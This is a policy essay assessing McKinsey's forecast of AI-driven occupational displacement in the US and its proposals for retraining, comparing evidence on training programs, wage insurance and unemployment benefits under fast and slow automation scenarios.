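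In the first version of the paper, Hyman and colleagues linked the high recent returns to a tight labor market, in which employers hire people they would normally pass over. In the newest version, they attribute the rise mainly to people moving into occupations less exposed to AI, and to a lesser extent to more courses in skills that complement AI. Both explanations may be true. If the tight market mattered a lot, the gains will shrink when jobs are scarce and displaced workers need them most.

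Trainees who aimed for another AI-exposed occupation gained about $1,040 a quarter, 29 percent less than the average for people from exposed jobs. An exposed occupation is one where AI could do many of the tasks, so this result doesn't apply to a nurse who learns to use an AI tool. But it is a reason for caution about moves that look easy because the old and new jobs share tasks, like the assistant's move into project coordination. Still, Hyman and colleagues estimate that in 25 to 40 percent of occupations, workers who retrain tend to get higher pay in more exposed work, with paralegals and other legal workers ranking highest.

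### Why do some programs work better?

Part of the gap between the federal and sector results comes from how much more training one group got than the other in each experiment. A trial can't show much of an effect from training if both groups get nearly the same amount. At Per Scholas, access to the program raised the share of people with a relevant credential from 8 to 54 percent. In the WIA experiment, access to training money raised the share with a credential from 24 to 29 percent.

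Sector programs also screen applicants. WorkAdvance required reading and math at a sixth- to tenth-grade level, depending on the site, and some sites required a clean drug test. Per Scholas looks for people who can finish the course but couldn't easily find a good job without it. Screening can't explain the gains by itself, because the control group passed the same screen, but the results apply only to people who would pass. A public agency that took everyone should expect smaller gains, since more people would drop out or fail the certification exam.

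Employers are closely involved in the best programs. Companies that hire from Per Scholas advise on its curriculum and hold practice interviews, so students learn what some employers want and meet people who can hire them. WorkAdvance more than doubled the share of people working in the industry they had trained for. Katz and colleagues find that earnings rose mostly because people got better-paid jobs, and less because more of them had jobs.

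Two WorkAdvance sites offer some evidence that a placement service with good contacts could not have achieved the same results without training. Both sites started by placing many people in jobs right away and later switched to training them first. Katz and colleagues take the change in results as a sign that the training matters.

Jacobs and Canedy also credit employer-led programs with the best results. In their data, 71 percent of people in registered apprenticeships and in training customized for an employer came out ahead, compared with 59 percent in ordinary occupational courses. The wage results weaken this evidence, because the apprentices' average score for wage growth was the same as that of people who got no training. More of the apprentices gained something, but the typical gain wasn't larger. In a small group who took short job-readiness courses, a slightly higher share, 73 percent,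 came out ahead.

Success falls steadily with age, from 75 percent of participants aged 15 to 19 to 47 percent of those aged 60 to 64. Some of this decline has nothing to do with training, because a 19-year-old's pay usually rises anyway. Older workers also have fewer years to earn back the cost of a course. Someone who has spent 30 years in an office usually earns more than a beginner and will struggle to match that pay in a new field. The sector trials can't show how such people would do, because Year Up takes nobody over 24 and the average age in the two Per Scholas trials was 33 and 31.

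The choice of occupation may matter as much as the quality of the teaching. Even an excellent course for nursing assistants leads to a low-paying job. The two programs whose students gained the most, Per Scholas and Year Up, trained people for jobs in information technology and finance, such as help desk technician. Those jobs paid well for someone without a degree. But they include many standardized tasks with results that are easy to check, the kind of work McKinsey expects automation to take over.

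So the most successful programs may have to find new jobs to train for. Their method could also work for construction or skilled hospital jobs, and Project QUEST's long-lasting gains in healthcare, including nursing, are encouraging. But the WorkAdvance sites that trained people for healthcare, manufacturing and transportation had weaker results, and it is hard to tell how much of that was due to the industries and how much to inexperience.

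### Could these programs serve millions?

About 9.5 million of McKinsey's transitioning workers have no direct pathway, or close to a million a year. WIOA's programs for adults and dislocated workers now give out about 200,000 training vouchers a year for $500 million, or $2,500 each. Offering every worker without a direct pathway a place like those at Per Scholas would take nearly five times as many places as there are vouchers now, at roughly three times the price per place.

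Good training organizations may be harder to find than funding. WorkAdvance was a fair test of whether other organizations could copy Per Scholas, because they had the same model, funding and expert advice, and they did less well. Their managers had to build relationships with local employers from scratch, which takes years, and a new program in another city would have to do the same. Researchers are now running a randomized trial of Per Scholas outside New York, which should show whether an experienced organization can repeat its own results in new places.

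The labor market could also run out of suitable openings. A few hundred graduates hardly affect New York's market for computer technicians, but 50,000 would compete with each other and push down pay. Some of the trainees in these trials also probably got jobs that other applicants would otherwise have had. A trial compares trainees with the control group, so its results don't include those applicants' losses. This matters less if employers are as short of workers as McKinsey expects, because more trainees would then fill jobs that would have stayed empty.

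The people in the sector trials resembled McKinsey's transitioning workers in some ways. Most had low incomes and no college degree, and over 75 percent were Black or Hispanic, groups that McKinsey expects to face more forced job changes. But they had volunteered for a new career and passed a screening, and most lived in or near large cities.

The Per Scholas trainees also started from much lower earnings than many displaced workers would. In year seven of the second Per Scholas trial, the average trainee earned $40,928, a clear success for people who had mostly been unemployed when they applied. The trainees in Hyman and colleagues' study had been earning about $40,000 a year, in 2010 dollars, before they entered the program. An office clerk who had earned that much could finish the Per Scholas course, earn as much as its average trainee and still make less than before the layoff, after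 inflation.

Not everyone in a job exposed to AI will need a retraining program. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* rates occupations by how well their workers could cope with losing a job. Of the 34.7 million people in the quarter of the workforce most exposed to AI, 23.9 million are in occupations that score above the median. The other 10.8 million are less well equipped. Many of them won't lose their jobs, but if training places are scarce, it would make sense to prioritize those who do.

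## Who would pay for the training and the lost wages?

Workers still have to pay rent while they attend a free course. Kutcher and Catlin argue, without giving figures, that lost wages can make even a short course unaffordable, and that someone with modest savings or a child to care for may be right to turn down training that would bring a good return over ten years.

Suppose a worker earns $38,000 a year in a shrinking occupation. A full-time course takes 12 weeks and costs $4,000, and finding a job afterwards takes another four weeks. The new job pays $44,000 a year. That $6,000 raise is about what trainees from AI-exposed jobs gained in Hyman and colleagues' study.

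| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Wages lost over 16 weeks, at $731 a week | $11,700 |
| Course fee | $4,000 |
| **Total cost** | **$15,700** |
| Raise per year | $6,000 |
| **Time to recover the cost** | **2.6 years** |

After ten years in the new job, the worker is about $44,300 ahead before tax. The course fee is only a quarter of the cost, so even if the course were free, the worker would still lose $11,700 in wages.

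The worker also needs cash to live on. If rent, food and other bills come to $2,400 a month, they total about $8,900 over 16 weeks, and the fee brings that to $12,900. *What happens to U.S. workers without access to Unemployment Insurance*, an article from the Washington think tank Equitable Growth, reports that 37 percent of respondents to a 2025 Federal Reserve survey could not have covered a $400 purchase with cash or its equivalent. Someone who put the $12,900 on a credit card at 22 percent interest and repaid it with the whole after-tax raise of about $400 a month would need four years and pay about $6,800 in interest. Few lenders would offer that much to a person who has just stopped working.

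The course may also fail to lead to the job. In the WIA experiment, only 41 percent of people who trained for a specific occupation found work in it. If the course in the example had the same odds, and everyone else got no raise, it would still be profitable on average, since 41 percent of $60,000 is $24,600. But 59 percent of the people who took it would lose $15,700. A household with savings can afford that risk, but one without savings could lose its home, so it may be right to refuse.

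The same course can be a much better investment for a worker who has already been laid off, though a layoff also leaves the worker less able to afford it. Suppose the alternative to training is now eight weeks of searching followed by a job at $32,000. Training adds only another eight weeks without pay, or about $4,900 in lost wages, and leads to a job that pays $12,000 a year more. The worker recovers the lost wages and the course fee in about nine months.

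The pathway grades don't seem to account for wages lost during training. Ramírez and colleagues include "wage preservation" among their conditions, but that appears to compare only pay in the old and new occupations. A worker earning $38,000 a year could lose nearly $19,000 in wages on a direct pathway with almost six months of full-time training.

*Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 6.1 million of the 37.1 million workers in jobs highly exposed to AI have little capacity to adapt, because of limited savings, age, scarce local opportunities or narrow skills. Most of the 6.1 million do clerical or administrative work, and 86 percent are women.

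### Who gains from the three incentives?

Kutcher and Catlin want governments to subsidize education, give tax incentives to people who retrain, and give tax breaks to companies. All three make training cheaper, but none replaces lost wages unless the education subsidy includes a living allowance.

Of the three, subsidized education probably suits low-paid workers best, because its value doesn't depend on how much tax they owe. But colleges may capture some of the money by raising fees. If a college responds to a $3,000 grant by raising its fee from $4,000 to $5,000, the student is only $2,000 better off. Existing subsidies also favor a different group, teenagers and young adults in higher education. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026), a framework of policy responses to AI, describes the subsidies as highly skewed toward them, with only a small fraction going to applied training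 such as apprenticeships.

A subsidy can also pay for training that people would have done anyway, as it did for about seven in ten people whose training WIA funded. If the same share held for a $4,000 grant, the government would spend about $13,300 for each additional person trained. A $12,900 grant that also covered living expenses would cost as little per additional person only if almost none of the recipients would have trained without it. This supports limiting living allowances to people with little savings, but it doesn't rule the allowances out, because they may also help people finish a course they would have started anyway.

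Tax incentives for individuals tend to favor the better paid. Deducting a $4,000 fee from taxable income saves someone in the 12 percent bracket $480 and someone in the 32 percent bracket $1,280. A credit takes the same amount off the tax of everyone who owes at least that much. The Lifetime Learning Credit, for example, covers 20 percent of fees, or $800 of a $4,000 fee, but can't exceed the tax a person owes. A single parent who has worked for only part of the year may owe no tax and so get nothing. The credit also arrives after the worker files a tax return, perhaps a year after paying the fee. A government could pay the credit in advance, and in full to people who owe no tax, but it would then work like a grant.

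A tax break for training would most benefit companies that already train many people. Suppose a firm spends $1 million a year on training and raises that to $1.1 million because of a 20 percent tax credit. The government gives up $220,000 in revenue for $100,000 of extra training. If the credit covered only the increase over the previous year, the government would give up $20,000, but companies would have an incentive to relabel ordinary meetings as training, or to cut training one year and claim the credit for restoring it the next.

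The company would also choose whom to train, and it might well choose engineers over mail sorters. The best argument for the tax break is that it would offset some of the risk of losing newly trained staff to a rival. The Job's *Economic Stabilizers*, a newsletter on workforce policy, reports that Google has endorsed a bill that would use tax credits to encourage training in AI skills.

### What can a displaced worker get now?

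WIOA training vouchers average about $2,500, less than the fee in the example. Local agencies may use WIOA money to help trainees with living costs, but they don't have to. The National Skills Coalition writes that the public workforce system has long lacked the resources and capacity to develop people's skills fully.

In a 2025 budget law, Congress extended Pell Grants, the main federal grants for low-income students, to job-training courses of eight weeks or more, starting in July 2026. The previous minimum was 15 weeks. These Workforce Pell grants are proportional to the length of the course. The maximum for a full academic year is about $7,400, so a student on a 12-week course with 360 hours of teaching would get around $3,000 at most. The government normally judges need by income from two years earlier, so a worker who has just lost a job can look better off than they are. A college's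 financial aid office can correct for this if the worker knows to ask.

The law also sets standards for the courses. At least 70 percent of students must finish, and at least 70 percent must find work. The fee can't exceed the graduates' "value-added earnings", which the law defines as their median earnings minus 150 percent of the poverty line. Because this formula ignores what students earned before the course, a course that attracts people who already earn $45,000 could pass without raising anyone's pay.

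Equitable Growth points out that the same law made deep cuts to food assistance and to Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes. These cuts make it harder for people to get by without a wage while they take a short course, even though the law made such courses easier to pay for.

Unemployment insurance is the main source of income for most laid-off employees. States typically pay about half of a low-paid worker's previous wage. Brookings' *Workforce capacity development and occupational transitions with dignity* puts the payments at a few hundred dollars a week for 16 to 26 weeks. Federal law bars states from cutting off claimants for being in state-approved training. But the payments are for people who lost their jobs through no fault of their own, so someone who quits to train usually gets nothing.

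The table applies these rules to the example worker, assuming benefits equal to half the old wage and the maximum Workforce Pell grant.

| | Laid off, then trains | Quits to train |
|---|---|---|
| Living costs for 16 weeks | $8,900 | $8,900 |
| Course fee | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Unemployment benefits | −$5,800 | $0 |
| Workforce Pell grant | −$3,000 | −$3,000 |
| **Still to find** | **$4,100** | **$9,900** |

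A clerk who sees the job disappearing and acts early gets $5,800 less than one who waits for the layoff. That is odd, because McKinsey expects the shift to take a decade, which gives many workers time to prepare. Few will prepare if they can't get help until they are out of work.

The table leaves out health insurance, which the economist Edwards (2026) considers the main obstacle to any program of long-term support for the unemployed. Workers who had insurance through their employer can usually keep it for a time, but they must pay the employer's share as well as their own. If that costs $700 a month, it adds about $2,600 over 16 weeks. They can instead buy a private plan or, if they qualify, enroll in Medicaid.

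Many people can't get unemployment benefits. States fund them with payroll taxes on traditional employers, so the self-employed, who numbered about 16.5 million in 2025 according to Equitable Growth, generally don't qualify. Neither do most people entering or reentering the labor market, or many part-time workers, whose earnings are too low. During the pandemic, Congress temporarily covered self-employed and gig workers, and the share of unemployed people who received benefits rose to as much as 88 percent. The share still varied widely by state. It was 90 percent in California and 25 percent in Florida, where benefits run out sooner.

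Unemployment insurance seems to be working badly even in its ordinary role. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* describes an analysis of 2026 data in which claims did not rise with unemployment. This could be because more of the unemployed are new graduates or contractors who don't qualify, or because people who qualify are giving up on the paperwork. Better administration would help only those who qualify.

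The federal program that came closest to paying for both training and lost wages was Trade Adjustment Assistance. It offered workers who lost their jobs to foreign competition free training and income support while they studied, for longer than ordinary unemployment benefits lasted. A clerk who lost a job to software wouldn't have qualified. The program also failed to reach many of the people it was meant for, with serious economic and political consequences, according to Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026). Congress let the program's authority to accept new groups of workers lapse in July 2022.

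The program had to establish that trade had caused each group's job losses, and a similar program for AI would find it even harder to establish the cause. An office may cut ten clerks because of new software, weak sales and a merger. Brookings notes that current trackers of AI job losses rely on indirect signs, such as layoffs in exposed occupations, and have no direct evidence that AI was a primary cause. It would be simpler to help anyone whose job has ended, whatever the reason. Three lessons that Jacob Leibenluft draws from the trade program, as the Economic Security Project summarizes them, support this approach: aid should match the scale of the disruption, arrive quickly, and leave workers free to make their own choices.

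### Insuring the wage

Wage insurance instead covers part of the difference in pay when someone loses a job and takes a lower-paid one, usually for a limited time. If the worker on $38,000 loses that job and accepts one at $30,000, a program that covers half the difference pays $4,000 a year.

Unemployment benefits stop when a person starts work, and wage insurance payments begin. Someone who gets $365 a week in benefits gains $212 a week by accepting the $30,000 job. Wage insurance raises that gain to $289, so the person is likely to accept the job sooner.

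*Insuring America's Workers in a New Era of Offshoring* (Brainard, Warren and Litan, 2005) proposed a federal wage insurance program at a time when people were worried about white-collar jobs moving abroad. Trade Adjustment Assistance already had a small version for workers aged 50 or over whose new jobs paid no more than $50,000. It covered half of their lost wages for up to two years, to a maximum of $10,000.

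In their 2024 study, Benjamin Hyman and his co-authors used that age limit to compare workers who were just old enough to qualify when they lost their jobs with workers who were slightly too young. The two groups should otherwise have had similar prospects. Those who qualified earned more over the long run, mainly because they spent less time without a job. The researchers also calculated that the program paid for itself, because people with jobs pay more tax and draw fewer benefits.

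This evidence is stronger than the evidence for most of the measures McKinsey proposes. But it comes from people around 50 who lost their jobs to trade, many of them in manufacturing, and a 30-year-old office clerk might respond differently. Wage insurance could also encourage younger workers to take the first job they find when training would have served them better. The study can't show what would happen if a million people a year were eligible and competed for the same vacancies.

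Wage insurance would do little for many of the people McKinsey is most worried about. In its model, the lowest-paid workers seldom have to take a pay cut, so most would have no loss to insure. A dishwasher who becomes a home health aide would get nothing. Nor would the worker in the first example, who needs money to cover 16 weeks without wages before starting a better job. Wage insurance suits people with more pay to lose, such as an experienced office manager who has to start again in a new field. Third Way's *AI Disruption Plan* argues for it on the grounds that retraining alone may not replace the income of many mid- and late-career workers.

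A 62-year-old who plans to retire at 65 would barely recover the cost of the 12-week course and would clearly lose money on a two-year course. Insurance against a pay cut is likely to be worth more to that person than any training subsidy. Someone with few savings needs money during the course instead, so a government that wanted to help both would need two programs.

Marketplace's *The case for wage insurance to offset future job disruption* (2024) describes wage insurance as a way to help lower-income workers into a new job quickly. That could still be right when a layoff forces someone from a steady job into one with fewer hours or a lower wage. It depends on whether low-paid workers can keep their pay when they change jobs, as McKinsey's model implies.

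### What do other plans add?

Brookings sorts possible responses to AI into four types, and calls for using all of them.

| Type | Purpose | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes | Slow the automation of jobs, without discouraging AI in general | Laws that require a human decision in sensitive cases; assessments of the effect on jobs before a company automates |
| Steers | Influence the choices of employers and workers | Recruiting people into nursing and the building trades; using government purchasing to reward companies that use AI to support workers |
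| Buffers | Reduce the harm when people lose work | Unemployment insurance, wage insurance, retraining |
| Shifts | Change the role of paid work or who owns the wealth | A shorter working week, public wealth funds, a guaranteed income |

McKinsey's three incentives are mostly buffers in this scheme, although a tax break that changes what employers do could also count as a steer. Brakes are a real alternative because they change how many people have to move, or at least how soon. States have already enacted some. In 2025, for example, Illinois banned replacing community college teachers and mental health professionals with AI. But these laws mainly cover licensed or public-facing professions, and many are meant to protect patients and students. They do little for office support, where McKinsey expects the largest losses.

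Several economists cited by Brookings, including Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, would also change how the tax code treats labor compared with capital. If a company gets better tax treatment for buying software than for employing people, a tax break for training partly offsets the imbalance. Correcting the imbalance itself might do more, but would be much harder politically.

Just under 6 percent of private-sector workers belong to a union, and the jobs most exposed to AI are the least likely to be unionized. A union could bargain for paid training time, early notice of automation, or first refusal on new vacancies, which would shift some of the cost from workers to their employer. The Economic Policy Institute's *A worker-centered approach to policy in the era of AI* focuses on this imbalance of power and argues that workers should be able to negotiate how employers use AI. Bargaining is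 unlikely to come in time for clerks in offices that have never had a union. New Jersey legislators have introduced bills for a "right to retraining", which might help such workers sooner.

A later Brookings paper, *Workforce policy for the age of AI*, predicts uneven effects on workers and favors targeted, adaptive policy over sweeping intervention. That is closer to McKinsey's approach, although targeted policy could include income support for people without savings as easily as training subsidies.

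Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation*, published in November 2026, also accepts that the speed and size of the job losses are uncertain, but argues that this is no excuse for failing to help workers now. The think tank's September article on unemployment insurance proposes federal minimum standards for benefits, automatic expansion when unemployment rises fast, and coverage for people in nontraditional work. It also describes a "jobseeker's allowance", a modest weekly payment for jobseekers who don't qualify for unemployment insurance, such as the self-employed and recent graduates.

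An allowance like that would help independent contractors who now get nothing. But if the rules required recipients to apply for jobs every week and accept any reasonable offer, they couldn't easily commit to a 12-week training course.

McKinsey's list looks especially narrow beside a plan from Anthropic, an AI company. For a scenario with less severe unemployment, Anthropic calls for training grants, reform of occupational licensing, and wage insurance, according to The Job. The first two closely resemble what Kutcher and Catlin propose. In *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026), Anthropic also asks employers to decide in advance how they will use the time AI frees up, instead of cutting jobs by default. Anthropic sells the technology that may displace these workers, so it has a reason to favor remedies that other people pay for. Still, its plan shows that wage insurance isn't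 a fringe idea, and the fact that a magazine article leaves it out of a list of three incentives doesn't mean that McKinsey opposes it.

### The case for McKinsey's narrower approach

In *Government Won't Help AI Job Transition*, Solon and Gramm argue against most of these additions. They think earlier attempts to cushion workers through economic change did little for them and raised costs for everyone else. They also think a larger safety net could leave millions of people idle. If McKinsey is right that employers will be short of workers, keeping people out of work for longer would be an expensive mistake.

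They have a point about the record, since federal training has often disappointed and many experts doubt that retraining can solve the problem, as Work Shift reports. But Equitable Growth looks at the same history of trade assistance and blames the program's failure to reach the people it was meant to help. These explanations lead to opposite policies, and both may be partly true. The objection about idleness is also much weaker against wage insurance, because only people with jobs can collect it.

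Cost is a stronger argument for restraint. If the roughly 1.1 million people forced to change occupation each year all took the course in the example, and the government paid the fee and all their living costs, it would spend about $14 billion a year. That is 28 times what WIOA's training vouchers cost now, and many workers would need longer courses. Litan argues in *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* that a well-designed insurance program would be affordable, but any plan on this scale needs Congress to agree on a new source of money.

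Some of McKinsey's other proposals reduce lost wages without a new benefit. Apprentices earn a wage from the first day, stackable credentials let people start earning sooner, and dropping an unnecessary degree requirement spares workers years of lost pay at no cost to the taxpayer. Where these measures work, they are better than subsidizing a long course. They work best for people whose employer has suitable openings, or whose new occupation doesn't take long to learn.

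For other people, the remaining gap may be small enough to fill without a large new program. The laid-off worker in the example is $4,100 short for a course that is likely to be a good investment. The government could lend that amount and collect $200 a month, half of the after-tax raise, for a little under two years. It could forgive the loan for anyone whose pay didn't rise, so that people aren't left with debt and no better job. If only 41 percent of borrowers got the raise and repaid, the government would lose an average of about $2,400 per borrower, roughly the price of one WIOA voucher.

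## Would the proposals still help if the forecast is wrong?

A worker who retrains or gets past a credential requirement needs a job that lasts long enough to justify the effort. McKinsey's proposals therefore depend on three assumptions: there will be enough jobs in growing occupations, those jobs will stay hard to automate, and the change will take about a decade.

The McKinsey Global Institute (MGI) used to be less definite about whether there would be enough jobs. In an older briefing, it expected enough work for everyone "barring extreme scenarios". *Generative AI and the future of work in America* (2023) modeled the mix of jobs but did not predict the total. Whether new jobs would absorb displaced workers was outside the scope of *Agents, robots, and us* (November 2025). The forecast of 5 million more jobs came only ten months later, so it has no track record.

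The second assumption matters most for office jobs. Estrada reports that MGI expects AI to help people in management and law more often than it replaces them, because those fields depend on judgment, coordination and accountability. But in 2025 MGI listed legal and administrative services among the work with the highest technical potential for automation. Both can be true if software drafts the contract and a lawyer takes responsibility for it. The lawyer's job would then depend on clients and courts continuing to want a person, rather than on what software can't do.

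Radiology is the McKinsey Global Institute's best example of a job that grew alongside AI. The number of US radiologists rose by about 3 percent a year between 2017 and 2024, and the Mayo Clinic has expanded its radiology staff by more than half since 2016 while deploying hundreds of AI models. However, radiologists have the protection of a medical license, which project coordinators lack.

Healthcare and building work look safer for now. MGI classes about a third of US jobs as "people-centric". About half the hours in those jobs go to physical activity that current technology can't replicate.

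MGI bases its third assumption on the history of earlier technologies. Electricity took more than 30 years to spread. Cloud computing became widely available in the mid-2000s, yet by 2023 only about a fifth of companies had moved most of their software to it.

### Why the range runs from 6 million to 16 million

How many people have to change occupation depends on how much work employers automate and how much less labor they need as a result. Small changes in either have a large effect. The imaginary economy with two occupations, which reproduced McKinsey's central numbers, shows why. The table shows what happens in it if automation removes a quarter more or a quarter fewer jobs and growth stays the same.

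| Millions of jobs | Slower | Central | Faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| First occupation: automation removes | 15 | 20 | 25 |
| First occupation: growth adds | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| **Workers who have to leave it** | **6** | **11** | **16** |
| Second occupation: automation removes | 12 | 16 | 20 |
| Second occupation: growth adds | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| **Net change in all jobs** | **+14** | **+5** | **−4** |

The example is invented, so its exact match with McKinsey's range is partly luck. But it shows how a 25 percent increase in job losses can raise the number of forced moves by almost half. Employers could cause that increase by automating 69 percent of work hours instead of 55 percent. They could also cause it by automating the same 55 percent but using less of the freed time for other work, so that 48 percent of the automated hours are displaced instead of 38 percent.

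In the faster column, the economy ends up with fewer jobs than it started with. If McKinsey's model gives similar results, "mobility, not scarcity" describes the middle and bottom of its range but may be wrong at the top. The example leaves out any extra jobs that faster automation could create by raising incomes or drawing in more investment.

### What McKinsey forecast before

| Published | Work hours automated | Workers who must change occupation | Average per year |
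|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 30% by 2030 | 11.8 million, 2022–2030 | 1.5 million |
| November 2025 | 57% technically possible, no date | No forecast | n/a |
| September 2026 | More than half by 2035 | 11 million by 2035 | 1.1 million |

Gioino notes that the 2026 total is close to the 2023 one. But it covers a longer period, so the yearly number has fallen by a quarter, while the expected amount of automation has risen. This could happen if employers use more of the freed time for other work, or if more growth happens within the occupations that automation affects. The difference could also just reflect a change of method.

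The change of method must be substantial, because McKinsey now describes a slower flow of workers in much more dramatic terms. McKinsey (2024) called the almost 12 million moves by 2030 "in line with the prepandemic norm", but in 2026 Ramírez and colleagues write that the shift may require the largest and most sustained workforce transformation in US history. The estimates for moves between broad occupational groups conflict in the same way. In 2023 MGI expected roughly nine million by 2030, or 1.1 million a year. It now expects 770,000 a year, which it puts at 3.6 times the historical rate.

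Counting net flows can't fully explain this, because MGI also based its 2023 count of pandemic moves on net changes in employment and still got 8.6 million. Until McKinsey reconciles the two methods, its statement that the coming decade is unprecedented deserves less weight than its list of shrinking jobs.

Even that list has partly changed since the 2023 forecast. In both forecasts, office support and customer service shrink while healthcare, construction and management grow. But in 2023 MGI expected jobs in transportation services to grow by 9 percent by 2030, partly because of online shopping, and it now lists transportation and logistics among the three groups with the largest expected losses. The categories may not match exactly, but someone who trained as a truck driver because of the first forecast would now be in a group expected to lose jobs.

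The 2023 forecast runs to 2030, so it is too early to judge fully. MGI expected generative AI to change professional work without eliminating many professional jobs, and that has held up so far. Its warning that labor shortages could last has held up less well, since employers had about ten million vacancies in April 2023 but workers were no longer scarce by late 2025.

The advice has hardly changed since 2023, when the McKinsey Global Institute told employers to hire for skills instead of credentials, train people on the job, and recruit from groups they tend to overlook, such as retirees and people with criminal records. It also recommended that industry groups and colleges share the cost of training, because employers worry that trained staff will leave. It conceded that employers' openness to unusual candidates during the pandemic might not last.

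McKinsey would probably recommend skills-based hiring whether 6 million or 16 million people had to move. Advice that stays the same when the forecast changes may still be good, but the forecast provides little of the support for it.

Advice about particular skills goes out of date faster. In a 2023 commentary, *Will generative AI be good for US workers*, McKinsey said it was following its own principles by hiring more people through apprenticeships and coding boot camps. By 2025, MGI listed coding among the skills that automation could disrupt most.

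### If AI advances much faster

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects far more change in the next two years than McKinsey does. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that AI able to replace all of a company's human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. It gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

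Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on an estimate by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically. The estimate has a wide range, from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues also extrapolated several other trends, which mostly point to dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Several of these trends come from Anthropic too, so they are not independent confirmation.

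The group's forecasts changed a lot within three months. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) still reported that they had barely moved. The most bullish forecaster then gave only a 50% chance that AI would reach the researcher milestone before 2029. The forecasts could change again, in either direction.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made a similar change. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. Patel's argument starts with mathematics, where AI barely managed high-school competition problems in 2024 and solved a Millennium Prize problem this year. AI does best where it can check its own answers, and AI research offers many such checks because a laboratory can measure whether a new training method produces a better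 model.

Patel doesn't think today's AI can do most office jobs. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) gives two examples: GPT-6 can solve famous mathematical problems but "can't be my video editor", and information technology is only about 1 percent of the economy. Patel expects AI to get good at AI research first, and then to advance as much in one year as it did from GPT-3 to GPT-6.

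If that is right, project managers' jobs would look safe until shortly before software could do them, and healthy employment figures in 2026 would be poor evidence that the jobs will last.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more skeptical. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil puts the chance of such an explosion in AI abilities before 2029 at around 20 percent. The main disagreement is over whether better AI can keep improving itself for long with a fixed amount of computing power and data. Erdil doubts that the evidence supports high confidence that it can, and gives 2040 as a median date for full automation.

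Even in the slowest of the three forecasts, every job is automatable by 2040, so many of McKinsey's growing jobs would have only a few good years after 2035. A 35-year-old who retrained in 2027 would be 48 by then.

Employers won't automate a job on the day it becomes possible, because contracts, old software and cautious lawyers will slow them down. But how long past technologies took to spread may be a poor guide to how long AI will take. People had to do the slow work of redesigning factories around electric motors, whereas AI that could do any office job could also do much of the work of installing itself.

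The next table shows how long a new job has to last to cover the cost of the training for it, if the training starts in January 2027. The first two rows use the 12-week course from the discussion of lost wages, followed by a four-week job search, so the new job starts in late April. The third row assumes $8,000 in fees, $76,000 in lost wages and a $20,000 raise.

| Training | Cost to the worker | Years the new job must last | Breaks even |
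|---|---|---|---|
| 12-week course after a layoff | $8,900 | 0.7 | January 2028 |
| 12-week course, giving up a job that pays $38,000 | $15,700 | 2.6 | End of 2029 |
| Two-year full-time course, giving up the same job | $84,000 | 4.2 | Early 2033 |

All three courses break even well before Erdil's median date, but only the two short ones do so before 2030, the latest date Patel expects. If office jobs vanished in 2028, even the cheapest course would barely pay for itself. A bachelor's degree in project management, which an assistant might not finish until 2031, looks like a poor investment unless one of the slow forecasts is right.

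Fast automation also means that a clerk whose job is about to disappear gives up less pay by studying. That favors short courses for work that software can't do, such as caring for patients or wiring a building.

But people-centric jobs can't absorb everyone. MGI puts about 40 percent of US jobs, or 63 million, in the group with the highest potential for automation. If a tenth of those workers moved into people-centric jobs, those occupations would have about 12 percent more workers. Pay would probably fall unless demand also rose, and former office workers with savings and degrees would compete with dishwashers who want to become home health aides.

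AI may also become able to do hands-on work. Erdil expects that in 2027 AI-controlled robots will be able to do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. A home health aide does more than laundry, and a robot that works in a demonstration may be too expensive for a private house. Still, a packager moving into fabrication should ask how soon the employer plans to buy robots.

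### If change is slow

BCG, a rival consulting firm, expects AI to change jobs quickly but replace them more slowly. It estimates that AI could eliminate 10 to 15 percent of US jobs in five years or "perhaps further in the future". That is about 17 million to 25 million jobs. The pace would be not far from McKinsey's if the losses happened within five years, and well below it if they took ten.

Employment data so far show little sign of mass displacement, but they do show some damage to young people's prospects. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. In *Generative AI* (2026), the Banque de France found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations than in others since late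 2022, but total headcount had not discernibly fallen.

Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Youth hiring also fell in Canadian jobs with little exposure to AI, so a weak job market, rather than AI, may explain part of the decline.

Slow automation would hurt young people most, because employers can shrink a department without firing anyone if they don't hire replacements for workers who retire. Suppose 2.5 percent of an occupation's workers retire each year and nobody replaces them. After ten years, 78 of every 100 workers remain. If demand for workers has fallen by 40 percent, 18 of them have to find other work. If the same fall takes 20 years, retirement alone reduces the 100 workers to 60, and nobody has to leave.

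McKinsey's proposals do little for young people who can't get a first job. A 23-year-old who never gets hired as a clerk has no old occupation to leave, so doesn't count as a transitioning worker, and can't join an apprenticeship for existing employees. Skills-based hiring might even hurt recent graduates, who have a degree but little experience to demonstrate. To help new entrants, employers would have to open some apprenticeships to them, as many already do.

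Slow change also weakens the case for a large new training program. If retirement accounts for most of the decline, fewer than 11 million people will need help, and the existing system will have more time to improve.

### Which proposals are worth doing anyway?

A proposal is a safe choice if it costs little, brings benefits soon and doesn't depend on knowing which occupations will be growing in 2035. The table shows which proposals meet these criteria.

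| Proposal | If office jobs shrink within a few years | If change is slow | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
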